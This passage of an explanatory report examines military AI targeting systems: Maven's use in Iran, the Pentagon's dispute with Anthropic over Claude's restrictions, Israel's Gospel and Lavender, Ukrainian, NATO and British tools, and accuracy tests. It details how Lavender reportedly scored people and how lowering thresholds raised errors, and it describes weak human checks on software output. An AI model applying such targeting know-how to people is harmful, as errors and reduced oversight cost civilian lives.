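| Planners had prepared the strike earlier | Helped with the shooter, the timing or the order |

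Sources disagree about Maven's role in choosing targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare cites senior officials as saying that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Sankar told CBS that people jump to the idea of "AI picking the targets", but "that's not what's happening."

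These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If officers asked the software to rank 3,000 known sites and then approved the top 1,000, one observer could say that AI generated the list and another that people picked the targets, and both would be partly right. Palantir also has reasons to stress to customers how productive the software is and to play down its role in deciding whom to strike.

Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published a count that separates targets the software proposed from targets that people had prepared. People had probably prepared most of the first day's list. The US chose when to attack, and headquarters, air defence sites and factories do not move, so staffs could study them beforehand through deliberate targeting. Sankar's two weeks of planning also could not have fitted into the first 24 hours. Outdated intelligence prepared in this way led to the strike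 on a school in Minab that had once been part of a military base.

As the war went on, the share of targets that software proposed probably grew, because mobile launchers and other surviving forces had to be found again. This is an inference from how such campaigns work, and no published figure confirms it. Steven Feldstein, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, described the strikes as made "with AI assistance". The evidence supports that description, but not the claims that AI selected 13,000 targets or that it only did the paperwork.

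### The dispute over Claude

The day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, including the language model in Maven. The dispute was over two restrictions in Anthropic's contract. According to an appeals court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". CSIS reports that the Pentagon had previously accepted these terms.

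In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Trump issued his order the next day, about an hour before the deadline, and Hegseth then announced he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk. In the same post, he barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The formal determination followed on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

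The Pentagon said that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). It also argued that a model with too many constraints might stop working during an operation. Amodei replied that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

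Officials say that a person made every final decision to strike in Iran, so the uses of Maven they have described there would not clearly have broken either restriction. US forces kept using Claude in the war after Trump's order, according to CBS News reporting cited in Ticong (2026), *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. That did not necessarily defy the order, because Hegseth had allowed six months for the handover. Claude's use in such a large campaign is some evidence that Anthropic's terms did not obstruct this kind of work. But the Pentagon was also bargaining over future uses. If it moved from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, the ban on autonomous warfare could matter a great deal, depending on how the contract defined autonomous warfare.

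Kane and Chaudhry criticize both positions. They object to leaving such basic policy decisions to private companies, but they also argue that the Pentagon is poorly placed to judge proper use alone when it lacks the staff and methods to test the models it buys. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 took the Pentagon's side. Kane and Chaudhry say it requires the department to end contracts with companies that limit how it uses their technology.

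The designation rests on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. A federal court in Northern California ruled for the company on the designation under one law. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable and rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business.

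On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court's full bench to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

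### Which models does Maven use now?

Maven no longer uses Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI. If both accounts are right, Maven probably switched around the start of summer.

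The rest of the department took longer. About 90% of its classified work had moved by 10 September, a week after the 180 days ran out. In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, said that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

Michael named two replacements that people were using on Maven, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In October, Sankar said the department used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can download and run on their own computers. People who build applications choose the model themselves. Neither man gave version numbers or said which model handles which part of targeting.

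Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He offered no test results. Sankar said that the change had no operational impact. That may be true of day-to-day work, but showing that the new models make no more errors than the old one would require comparing them on the same tasks. Testers also can't infer much about Grok's mistakes from what they learned about Claude's.

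The Pentagon also concluded that it should never again depend on one supplier. On 1 May it raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Some of the new suppliers set their own limits. Scientific American reported that OpenAI signed its deal within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, accepted the Pentagon's terms, and then hurriedly added protections against surveillance after protests.

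Replacing Claude would not have made the yellow boxes any more or less accurate, because they come from the separate vision models.

### From targeting to budgets

The number of Maven users has grown quickly. A 2024 contract covered thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026, every combatant command used Maven (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). In September, James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000, and he linked the increase to the war (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

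Most of those people probably never handle a target. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports Stanley as saying that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. According to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. The 100,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people use AI to choose what to strike.

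The Marine Corps has gone furthest towards giving everyone the software. Since 1 October 2026, authorised personnel at every level of the commands it lists have been able to get accounts, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). The official message describes Maven as owned by the government and operated by a contractor. The Pentagon's contract with Palantir for the software now has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

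In a March memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a formal acquisition programme, or program of record, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that it finished the change. The memo also gave the Chief Digital and AI Office sole oversight of the software. In November the Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles.

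Feinberg wants Maven to be central to a plan to connect the sensors, shooters and headquarters of all the services. An April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon had neither a framework to guide that plan nor concrete goals for measuring its progress. CSIS says Maven's role in the plan will depend on fixing such problems.

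Computing power is another constraint. Mazol said the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and it has asked Congress to pay for secure ones. Stanley is concerned about supply chains. After 13,000 targets in 38 days, he said, the department has to work out whether they could sustain a war of that intensity for months or years, and he wants to use the same data tools to plan for it.

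## How do other armed forces use target-selection software?

Maven Smart System combines detection, the choice of weapon and the order to fire on one screen, while other armed forces often use separate programs for these jobs. Israel's two best-known tools propose buildings and people to strike. Ukraine's GIS Arta suggests which guns should fire at targets that soldiers have already found, and other Ukrainian software picks out targets in video from the front. NATO has bought its own version of Maven, and Britain is building a targeting network called Asgard. Most of the public detail about the Israeli tools comes from unnamed officers whose accounts the military contradicts, while information about the NATO and British systems comes mainly from official announcements.

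### Gospel and buildings

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures that the Israeli military believes militants operate from. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who studies these tools, says in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) that Gospel classifies buildings by use, such as private, commercial or military. He adds that much less is known about Gospel than about Lavender, its counterpart for people. Human Rights Watch, in *Gaza*, says that both tools rely on machine learning.

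The Israeli military has promoted its Gospel system. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that Gospel helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, but there seems to be no public count of how many Gospel proposed.

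### How Lavender scores people

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, made the Lavender program public. According to the investigation's sources, the program gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person is to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

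Woodcock and Rehak, who rely partly on such journalism, say the data include phone locations, call records, surveillance video, payments and family ties. They identify the technique as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers would normally train a classifier on examples of both militants and civilians, but here the military has a list of known militants and no certain information about anyone else. The model learns which patterns set the people on the list apart, then scores everyone by how closely they match those patterns.

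The quality of the list of known militants therefore matters a great deal. Suppose 100 people share a pattern of phone use and 50 of them are militants. If the military has a fifth of all militants on file, about 10 of the 100 will be on its list. A common version of the method divides that 10% by one fifth and correctly gets 50%, but this works only if the militants on file are typical of the rest. If the pattern is typical of junior fighters, and the military has only one in 50 of them on file, then one person in the group will be on the list and the same calculation gives 5%. The error can also go the other way if the list includes civil defence workers, because the model will then give high scores to people who behave like them.

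It isn't public whether Lavender makes this exact calculation, but both problems seem likely to have affected it. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's internal security ministry.

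A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious signs include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, though a family displaced by war may well change phones and move often too.

### What the officers said

Six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war told +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, that the military relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks. Four of them said Lavender marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior.

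B. described 37,000 as the peak. The number rose when officers lowered the threshold, which they did on days when they ran short of targets. Lowering it probably also raised the error rate. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 people with the highest scores are not militants, and 20% of the next 10,000 are not. A threshold low enough to include both groups would wrongly mark 2,500 of the 20,000 people, or 12.5%.

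The investigation's error rate of about 10% comes from a check the military reportedly made about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The military then let officers act on the program's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were not militants. A sample of that size gives a fairly precise error rate for the threshold in use at the time, but not for a lower one set later. The result also depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation. One source called that boundary vague, and asked whether it included someone who had left Hamas or who helped it without pay.

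B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a wrongly marked man. B. said a common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

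This would still count as having a human in the loop, because a person approved each target. B. also said that permission to bomb depended on a separate assessment of expected civilian harm. Two sources said the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant during those weeks. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted officers when they had entered their family homes, where the military usually bombed them.

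### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of this. In a 2024 statement to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed militants whom forces could attack. Under the military's directives, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

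That last denial is hard to reconcile with a public lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, in which the officer who headed the AI centre of the military's Unit 8200 described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage. Ranking people by their likeness to militants is very close to predicting who is a militant. The officer did not call the system Lavender, and he stressed that people make the decisions.

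The denial about human checks is harder to assess because it mostly concerns what the directives require, while the officers described what people did and what their superiors allowed. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, consider tools like Lavender only "a very preliminary" part of the process. Later steps might well reduce the harm from a strike, for example by changing the bomb or the timing, but they would not necessarily reveal that the man in the house was a civil defence worker unless someone checked his identity again.

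### What has emerged since

On a page first published in June 2024, the IDF names Habsora and Lavender as tools it uses. The remaining dispute is over what the tools do and how carefully people check their output.

The largest addition to the testimony is *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary that premiered in Venice in September 2026 and takes its title from the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor, who directed it, say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. That is four times as many witnesses as in the 2024 investigation, but the evidence has not grown in proportion, because everyone who appears on screen is anonymous, Abraham also reported the earlier story, and he and Szor had already published some of the testimony.

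The military replied on 1 October, according to Ben Kimon (2026) in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. It said that AI "has never independently selected targets", that only authorised intelligence officers identify them, and that operational commanders decide whether to strike. It denied that its directives had ever automatically allowed a fixed number of civilian deaths per target. It also argued that the soldiers in the film knew only the early, intelligence stages and were guessing about the rest. This is a fair criticism of anything they said about later approvals, but it is much weaker against the claims about Lavender, because identifying people was these officers' own job.

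Other reporting partly supports the officers' accounts. The NZ Herald carried a report based on interviews with more than a dozen people, some of whom said that Israel had greatly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept and that automation had made this possible. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) investigated individual strikes, including one on a family named Obeid, and attributed them to Lavender. Outsiders would find this difficult to prove, because the remains of a house do not show how its owner came to be on a list. Human Rights Watch said it had not been possible to document when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other methods.

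Public evidence shows that Israel used software to produce targets in Gaza, and strongly suggests that the software ranked people by their similarity to known militants. The figures of 37,000 people, 20 seconds and 10% come only from unnamed officers, and the military has not released records that would confirm or refute them.

### Is error the main problem?

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the greater danger was speed. The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014 and roughly three times the daily pace. The laws of war apply to attacks one at a time, so in Ben Daniel's view thousands of separate approvals can each look defensible while the total is catastrophic. This objection would hold even if Lavender were perfectly accurate. *The Israel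 Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise concludes that Israel's use of AI has been more about speed than accuracy.

Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel argues that software removed that shortage.

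Policy decisions also contributed to the scale of the bombing. According to +972 Magazine, the Israeli military had decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target regardless of rank, which expanded the list from a few dozen senior people to tens of thousands. Without that decision, the military would have had little use for Lavender. In the same account of the cabinet meeting, Netanyahu replied that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. The bombing might therefore have been just as heavy without the software, though commanders would have found it harder to justify each strike.

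### From Gaza to Iran

In 2026 Israel used AI against Iran. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about a new, classified platform that searches streams of data for clues to the lives and movements of Iranian leaders. Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* reports that the Israeli military has started using AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks by themselves, in classified systems. The article also says that the military uses AI to detect missile launchers and to coordinate hundreds of strikes in Iran and Lebanon.

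The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing The Economist, reports that Israeli planners arrived at joint preparations for the war with thousands of Iranian targets, each already matched with a munition. The targets included headquarters, leaders' homes, missile launchers and factories. An unnamed general who knew both countries' operations said that Israel had given its software "more autonomy" to generate targets than the general would ever have been allowed. This account is second-hand, and the autonomy it describes is in generating targets, not in striking them. It fits the view that planners had prepared many of the war's first targets well in advance.

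### How Ukraine assigns its guns

With Ukraine's GIS Arta software, people choose the target and the software selects which unit fires at it. Its developers produced it before Russia's full-scale invasion, using lessons from the fighting in the Donbas that began in 2014, according to *UKRAINE CONFLICT*, an article in a defence magazine. Targets come from drones, radars that locate enemy guns, satellite images and observers with mobile phones. New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* describes how a user selects a target on a touchscreen and the software highlights the artillery batteries within range. The software also accounts for which munition suits the target, so it might assign soldiers in the open to a mortar team and a vehicle to an artillery unit. Several guns in different places can fire at the same target, which lets the batteries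 stay spread out.

Matching guns to targets, as GIS Arta does, does not require machine learning. Ordinary pairing software does this with fixed rules about range, distance and suitable munitions, and the public descriptions of GIS Arta do not mention a learned model. A person chooses the target and a crew fires the gun, but it is less clear who else has to approve the shot.

New America gives a best-case time of 30 to 45 seconds from acquiring a target to a fire mission. In Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”*, a senior NATO official says that Ukrainian soldiers using such software can prepare a PzH 2000 howitzer to fire in 50 seconds, while German and Dutch forces need 20 minutes. The gun is the same, but software may not explain the whole gap, because soldiers in a war practise constantly and peacetime armies may keep safety checks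 that Ukraine has shortened.

Kropyva, an app that Ukrainian volunteers developed in 2014, does a similar job. A scout enters a target's coordinates and the nearest battery receives them. According to *….and now something entirely different…*, a post on the Substack newsletter xxtomcooperxx, Kropyva cut the average time to deploy a howitzer battery to three minutes, a fifth of the previous time. The post also reports cuts from three minutes to one for engaging an unplanned target, and from five minutes to 30 seconds for returning fire against enemy artillery. It does not say who measured these times.

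Speeding up orders further would save little time. A 155 mm shell takes about 75 seconds to travel 25 kilometres, according to RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*. Cutting the order time from 45 seconds to 30 would therefore shorten the combined order and flight time by only about an eighth. Finding the right target probably takes much longer.

### How Ukraine searches its video

Machine learning matters more at the earlier step of identifying targets. In 2025 a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, quoted by Chatham House, said that AI processes over 50,000 video streams from the front line each month, which helps to identify targets and "put them on a map". That is about 1,700 streams a day, far more than most headquarters could watch closely.

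The quotation does not name the system, but the description fits Delta, the defence ministry's digital battlefield map, where units share the positions of friendly and enemy forces. After a vision model marks a vehicle, a system of this kind has to calculate the vehicle's coordinates from the drone's position and camera direction. If that calculation is wrong, artillery can fire at the wrong place even though the model labelled the vehicle correctly. Once the vehicle is on the map, someone can send its location to a gun crew through a tool such as GIS Arta.

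Ukraine has not published an error rate for this detection or said exactly what a person must check before a detected object becomes a target. Decoys are a difficulty, because a model that identifies howitzers only by shape should also classify a good wooden replica as a howitzer.

Ukrainian troops also get satellite images from the US company Vantor on their own devices. NDTV's *How Ukraine's Satellite Intelligence Move Is Saving Money, Time, Lives* reports that AI alerts them to unusual activity and helps them plan drone routes, and that the images have cut the time to locate and strike Russian equipment by almost 90%. It doesn't give the original time or say who measured the reduction, so the figure is more like a promotional claim than evidence.

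### NATO's Maven

NATO bought a version of Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which runs its military operations, only six months after outlining what it wanted. It finalised the contract with Palantir on 25 March 2025, according to DefenseScoop. NATO's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) describes how staff at the centre, in Norway, were learning to use the software by August 2025.

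In March 2026, a NATO admiral told Janes that the alliance was installing Maven in all its operational headquarters to improve "situational understanding and decision making". The headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands already had it, and the one at Norfolk, Virginia, was due to start in April or May.

On 22 June the software reached what NATO (2026) calls "full technical operational capability", meaning it met all of the command's requirements. NATO's security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network, so staff can use it in real missions as well as exercises. NATO said further installation at subordinate headquarters was still to come, so the term does not mean that installation was complete.

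NATO's version of the Maven Smart System differs from the American one in who controls it and which models it runs. In *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, Rozouvan reports that Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, says NATO owns the system and keeps the data on its own servers. The system supports models from France's Mistral and the US company Meta, and NATO added more than 50 applications in 2025.

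The best-documented use so far is running exercises. During Steadfast Deterrence 2026, which ended in May, the software automated "scripting and opposition forces responses", according to the German general who commands the Joint Warfare Centre. It helped write the events that participants had to deal with and the moves of the imaginary enemy, so a mistake would distort an exercise rather than a real operation. NATO also describes the software as a "day-to-day workbench" for exercise teams.

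There seems to be no public report that NATO has used its version of Maven to choose a target for a real strike. The American record with Maven is only a rough guide to NATO's use of the system, because the alliance uses different models and has so far described using it mostly for different work.

### Britain's Asgard

The British Army's Asgard is closer to the complete chain that the US Army tried at Yuma. According to Rozouvan, in *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*, information can come from a drone, a radar or a human observer. AI then identifies and prioritises targets and suggests weapons to destroy them. The British Army calls the sequence "sense, identify, weapon, decide, effect". The decision comes after the software has suggested a weapon, so the person deciding sees the target and a way to destroy it together.

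Forces News reports that the defence secretary announced Britain's Project Asgard in October 2024, the Ministry of Defence awarded contracts in January 2025, and soldiers had a prototype four months later. Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD; the British Army's path to doubling lethality* says they tried it in Estonia during Exercise Hedgehog, where the British Army's 4th Light Brigade worked as part of an Estonian division. Besides the software, Asgard introduced a data system for small units on foot and the DART 250, a drone that destroys itself on impact. The DART 250 has three times the range of Britain's existing ground-launched rockets, according to a British Army report quoted in Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*.

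General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, said in a British Army announcement that Asgard "helps double our lethality" and that "What took hours, now takes minutes." The announcement does not explain how lethality was measured, and a longer-range drone could raise it without AI.

Asgard's status in late 2026 is a little unclear. Walker said in July 2025 that the system "now sits at the heart" of the British force in Estonia, but POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, calls what soldiers used there a prototype that will receive upgrades beyond 2026. The government planned another test for the second quarter of 2026, according to Army Technology (2025), but there seem to be no public results. No public account describes Asgard being used in a real strike. The system is due to become part of a £1 billion "digital targeting web" linking all of Britain's forces by 2027.

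Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, cites a report that insiders did not rule out letting the AI act independently if "ethical and legal considerations changed". This implies that a person has to approve strikes today. It also suggests that the restriction is a policy the Army could lift without building a new system.

### Russia and China

Russia has a fast targeting process in the field, but there is much less evidence that machine learning makes it fast. RUSI describes tactics in which Russian forces provoke Ukrainian guns into firing, then locate them with radar and drones. When the system works, Russian forces can complete the targeting cycle in three minutes, which is close to the physical limit, but in other cases they take 30 minutes. Ukrainian artillery officers, who have little reason to praise Russian forces, told RUSI that this return fire is very fast and accurate.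 But radar can locate a gun from the path of its shell by ordinary calculation, without machine learning. Chatham House says that both sides in Ukraine use AI to select targets, but it does not name a Russian system.

The public record on China consists mostly of ambitions. Its 2019 defence white paper said that warfare was moving towards "intelligent" forms. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military describe a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI would help find weak points in an enemy's network of forces and direct strikes against them. Neither source shows that a particular program is in service, or what an officer would have to approve before it led to a strike. China may still have such a system, since Lavender was secret until officers talked about it.

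### Comparison

| System | What it selects | What a person must do before a strike | Status in late 2026 | Main type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel (Israel) | Buildings and other structures | An intelligence officer identifies the target and a commander approves the strike, according to the military | Used in Gaza | Military statements and unnamed officers |
| Lavender (Israel) | People | An analyst verifies the target independently, according to the military; officers describe a 20-second check that the target was male | Used in Gaza; current use unclear | Unnamed officers, whom the military contradicts |
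| GIS Arta (Ukraine) | Shooters | Choose the target and fire the gun; further approval unclear | In wartime use | Research institute, press and a NATO official |
| Video detection (Ukraine, probably in Delta) | Objects in video, such as vehicles | Unclear | In wartime use | A deputy minister's statement |
| NATO's Maven Smart System | No public report of selecting real targets | Unclear | Cleared for missions; used in exercises | NATO announcements |
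| Asgard (Britain) | Targets, and weapons to strike them | Decide after the software suggests a weapon | Prototype | Army statements, press and a campaign group |
| Russian radar-and-drone targeting | Enemy guns, with no machine learning reported | Unclear | In wartime use | Ukrainian officers' accounts to RUSI |
| Chinese systems | Unknown | Unknown | Published ambitions only | Chinese policy and US government reports |

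## Do the systems make fewer mistakes than people?

In some tests the systems make fewer mistakes than people, but the answer depends on what counts as a mistake. Identifying an object, making a workable plan and avoiding harm to civilians are separate skills. A vision model can correctly label a truck and a planning tool can pick a battery able to destroy it, but the strike still kills a civilian if the driver was a farmer. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites officials who say the strike on the school in Minab killed at least 168 people. That strike likewise resulted from a mistake about the target, not from a missile that missed.

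No published test has measured one system on all three. The exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000 mainly tested staffing. Lavender's reported error rate of about 10% covers only identification.

### Identifying objects

The best-known comparison favours people. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to about 30%. The numbers cover several types of imagery and appear to come from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which was using Maven in live-fire exercises. There seems to be no public account of how many images the test used, whether the soldiers and the software saw the same ones, or how long the soldiers had to look.

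The figures also leave out false alarms. A model that labelled every vehicle a tank would identify 100% of the tanks but be useless for telling them from other vehicles. Judging a detector requires both the share of real tanks it finds and the share of its detections that are wrong.

A model that finds 60% of tanks can still help a person who finds 84%, if it finds some that the person misses. If their misses were unrelated and they searched separately, together they would miss only about 6% of the tanks (0.40 × 0.16). The real figure would be higher, because a tank under a camouflage net is hard for both to find. The benefit also depends on the person searching the whole image. An analyst who looks only at the model's boxes cannot find the 40% of tanks that it missed. If that analyst confirms 84% of the real tanks in the boxes, the pair finds about 50% of all the tanks, fewer than either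 would find alone.

Sometimes nobody would otherwise have searched an image or had time to watch a video, and in those cases even a mediocre detector is an improvement. People can also miss a lot when they do watch. Katrina Manson, whose book on Project Maven is the source of most public figures on the system's accuracy, describes five people watching drone video all day and still missing a lot (Bateman and Manson, 2026, in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*).

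### Accuracy depends on the place

The early models made many mistakes. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that they labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017, and identified trees as people and rocks as buildings in Afghanistan the next year. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

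The models improved, but gains in one place did not necessarily carry over to another. Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The team responded by collecting more satellite images and asking companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, according to Manson.

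| Where and when | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, from late 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | False alarms as a share of all detections |
| New terrain, first models | Below 30%, at times below 10% | "Detection accuracy", not defined further |
| Afghanistan, then the Philippines | 70%, then 30% | "Success rate", not defined further |
| Ukraine, long after Maven arrived | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | False alarms for the area searched |
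| Tank test reported in 2024 | 60% for Maven, 84% for soldiers | Tanks correctly identified |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be put on one graph to show progress. The second row comes from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which notes that The Intercept cited Manson's figures without linking them to Somalia.

The Ukrainian figure of ten wrong detections per square kilometre gives the best idea of an analyst's workload. An area 20 kilometres by 20 would produce 4,000 of them, and one person spending five seconds on each would need more than five and a half hours to reject them all. Analysts can reduce the number by raising the confidence threshold, but they will then miss more real targets. They can also review detections faster. Kraus quotes an officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm in a "rapid staccato: 'Accept.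 Accept. Accept.'"

### What has anyone measured since 2024?

Little is publicly known about how accurate Maven is today. The 60% figure is more than two years old, and developers have retrained the models since then, so it is not a reliable measure of the current system. The Pentagon has not published a newer figure. Current models may well be much better, but outsiders cannot tell by how much, or how well they perform in places they were not trained on.

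The most recent evidence comes from Maven algorithms that developers adapted to run on drones and recognise Chinese warships. In the summer of 2025, the developers showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says that automatic target recognition on these drones has not been successful overall, partly because the software is difficult to install on many different aircraft and the algorithms arrived late.

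Some of the people she interviewed argued that lower accuracy would be acceptable in a war at sea, because civilian ships would have had time to leave the area and almost anything the software found would be hostile. This is reasonable if the area is in fact empty of civilians. An accuracy figure alone is a poor measure of harm, since a false alarm that might only waste a missile over open water could kill a family in a town.

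### Three experiments on planning

The evidence on planning is more favourable to the software. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams had about two weeks to build tools, and the Air Force then compared results with and without the tools.

| | People alone | Software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
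| DASH-1: mixed problems, such as striking a target or refuelling aircraft | No separate scores published | Staff using it decided seven times faster | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH-2: choosing a weapon for a known target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with people, but some plans would not work |
| DASH-3: unfamiliar problems involving several services | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute | 97% of the best tool's plans viable |

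In DASH-1, a staff of Americans and Canadians worked through one combat scenario by hand and then a similar one with AI tools. With the tools, the staff handled twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Because the AI run came second, some of the gain may have come from practice.

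"On par with human error" could also mean either that the same share of answers was wrong or that the same number was. Because the number of answers tripled, the same share would mean the staff had about three times as many wrong answers to catch, while the same number would mean the share fell by about two thirds. The Air Force did not publish the count needed to tell which it meant.

### Fast plans that would not work

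DASH-2 tested what the Air Force calls "match effectors", essentially pairing targets with shooters. The official and press accounts seem to differ on how well the software did.

Henley's article for the Air Force, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

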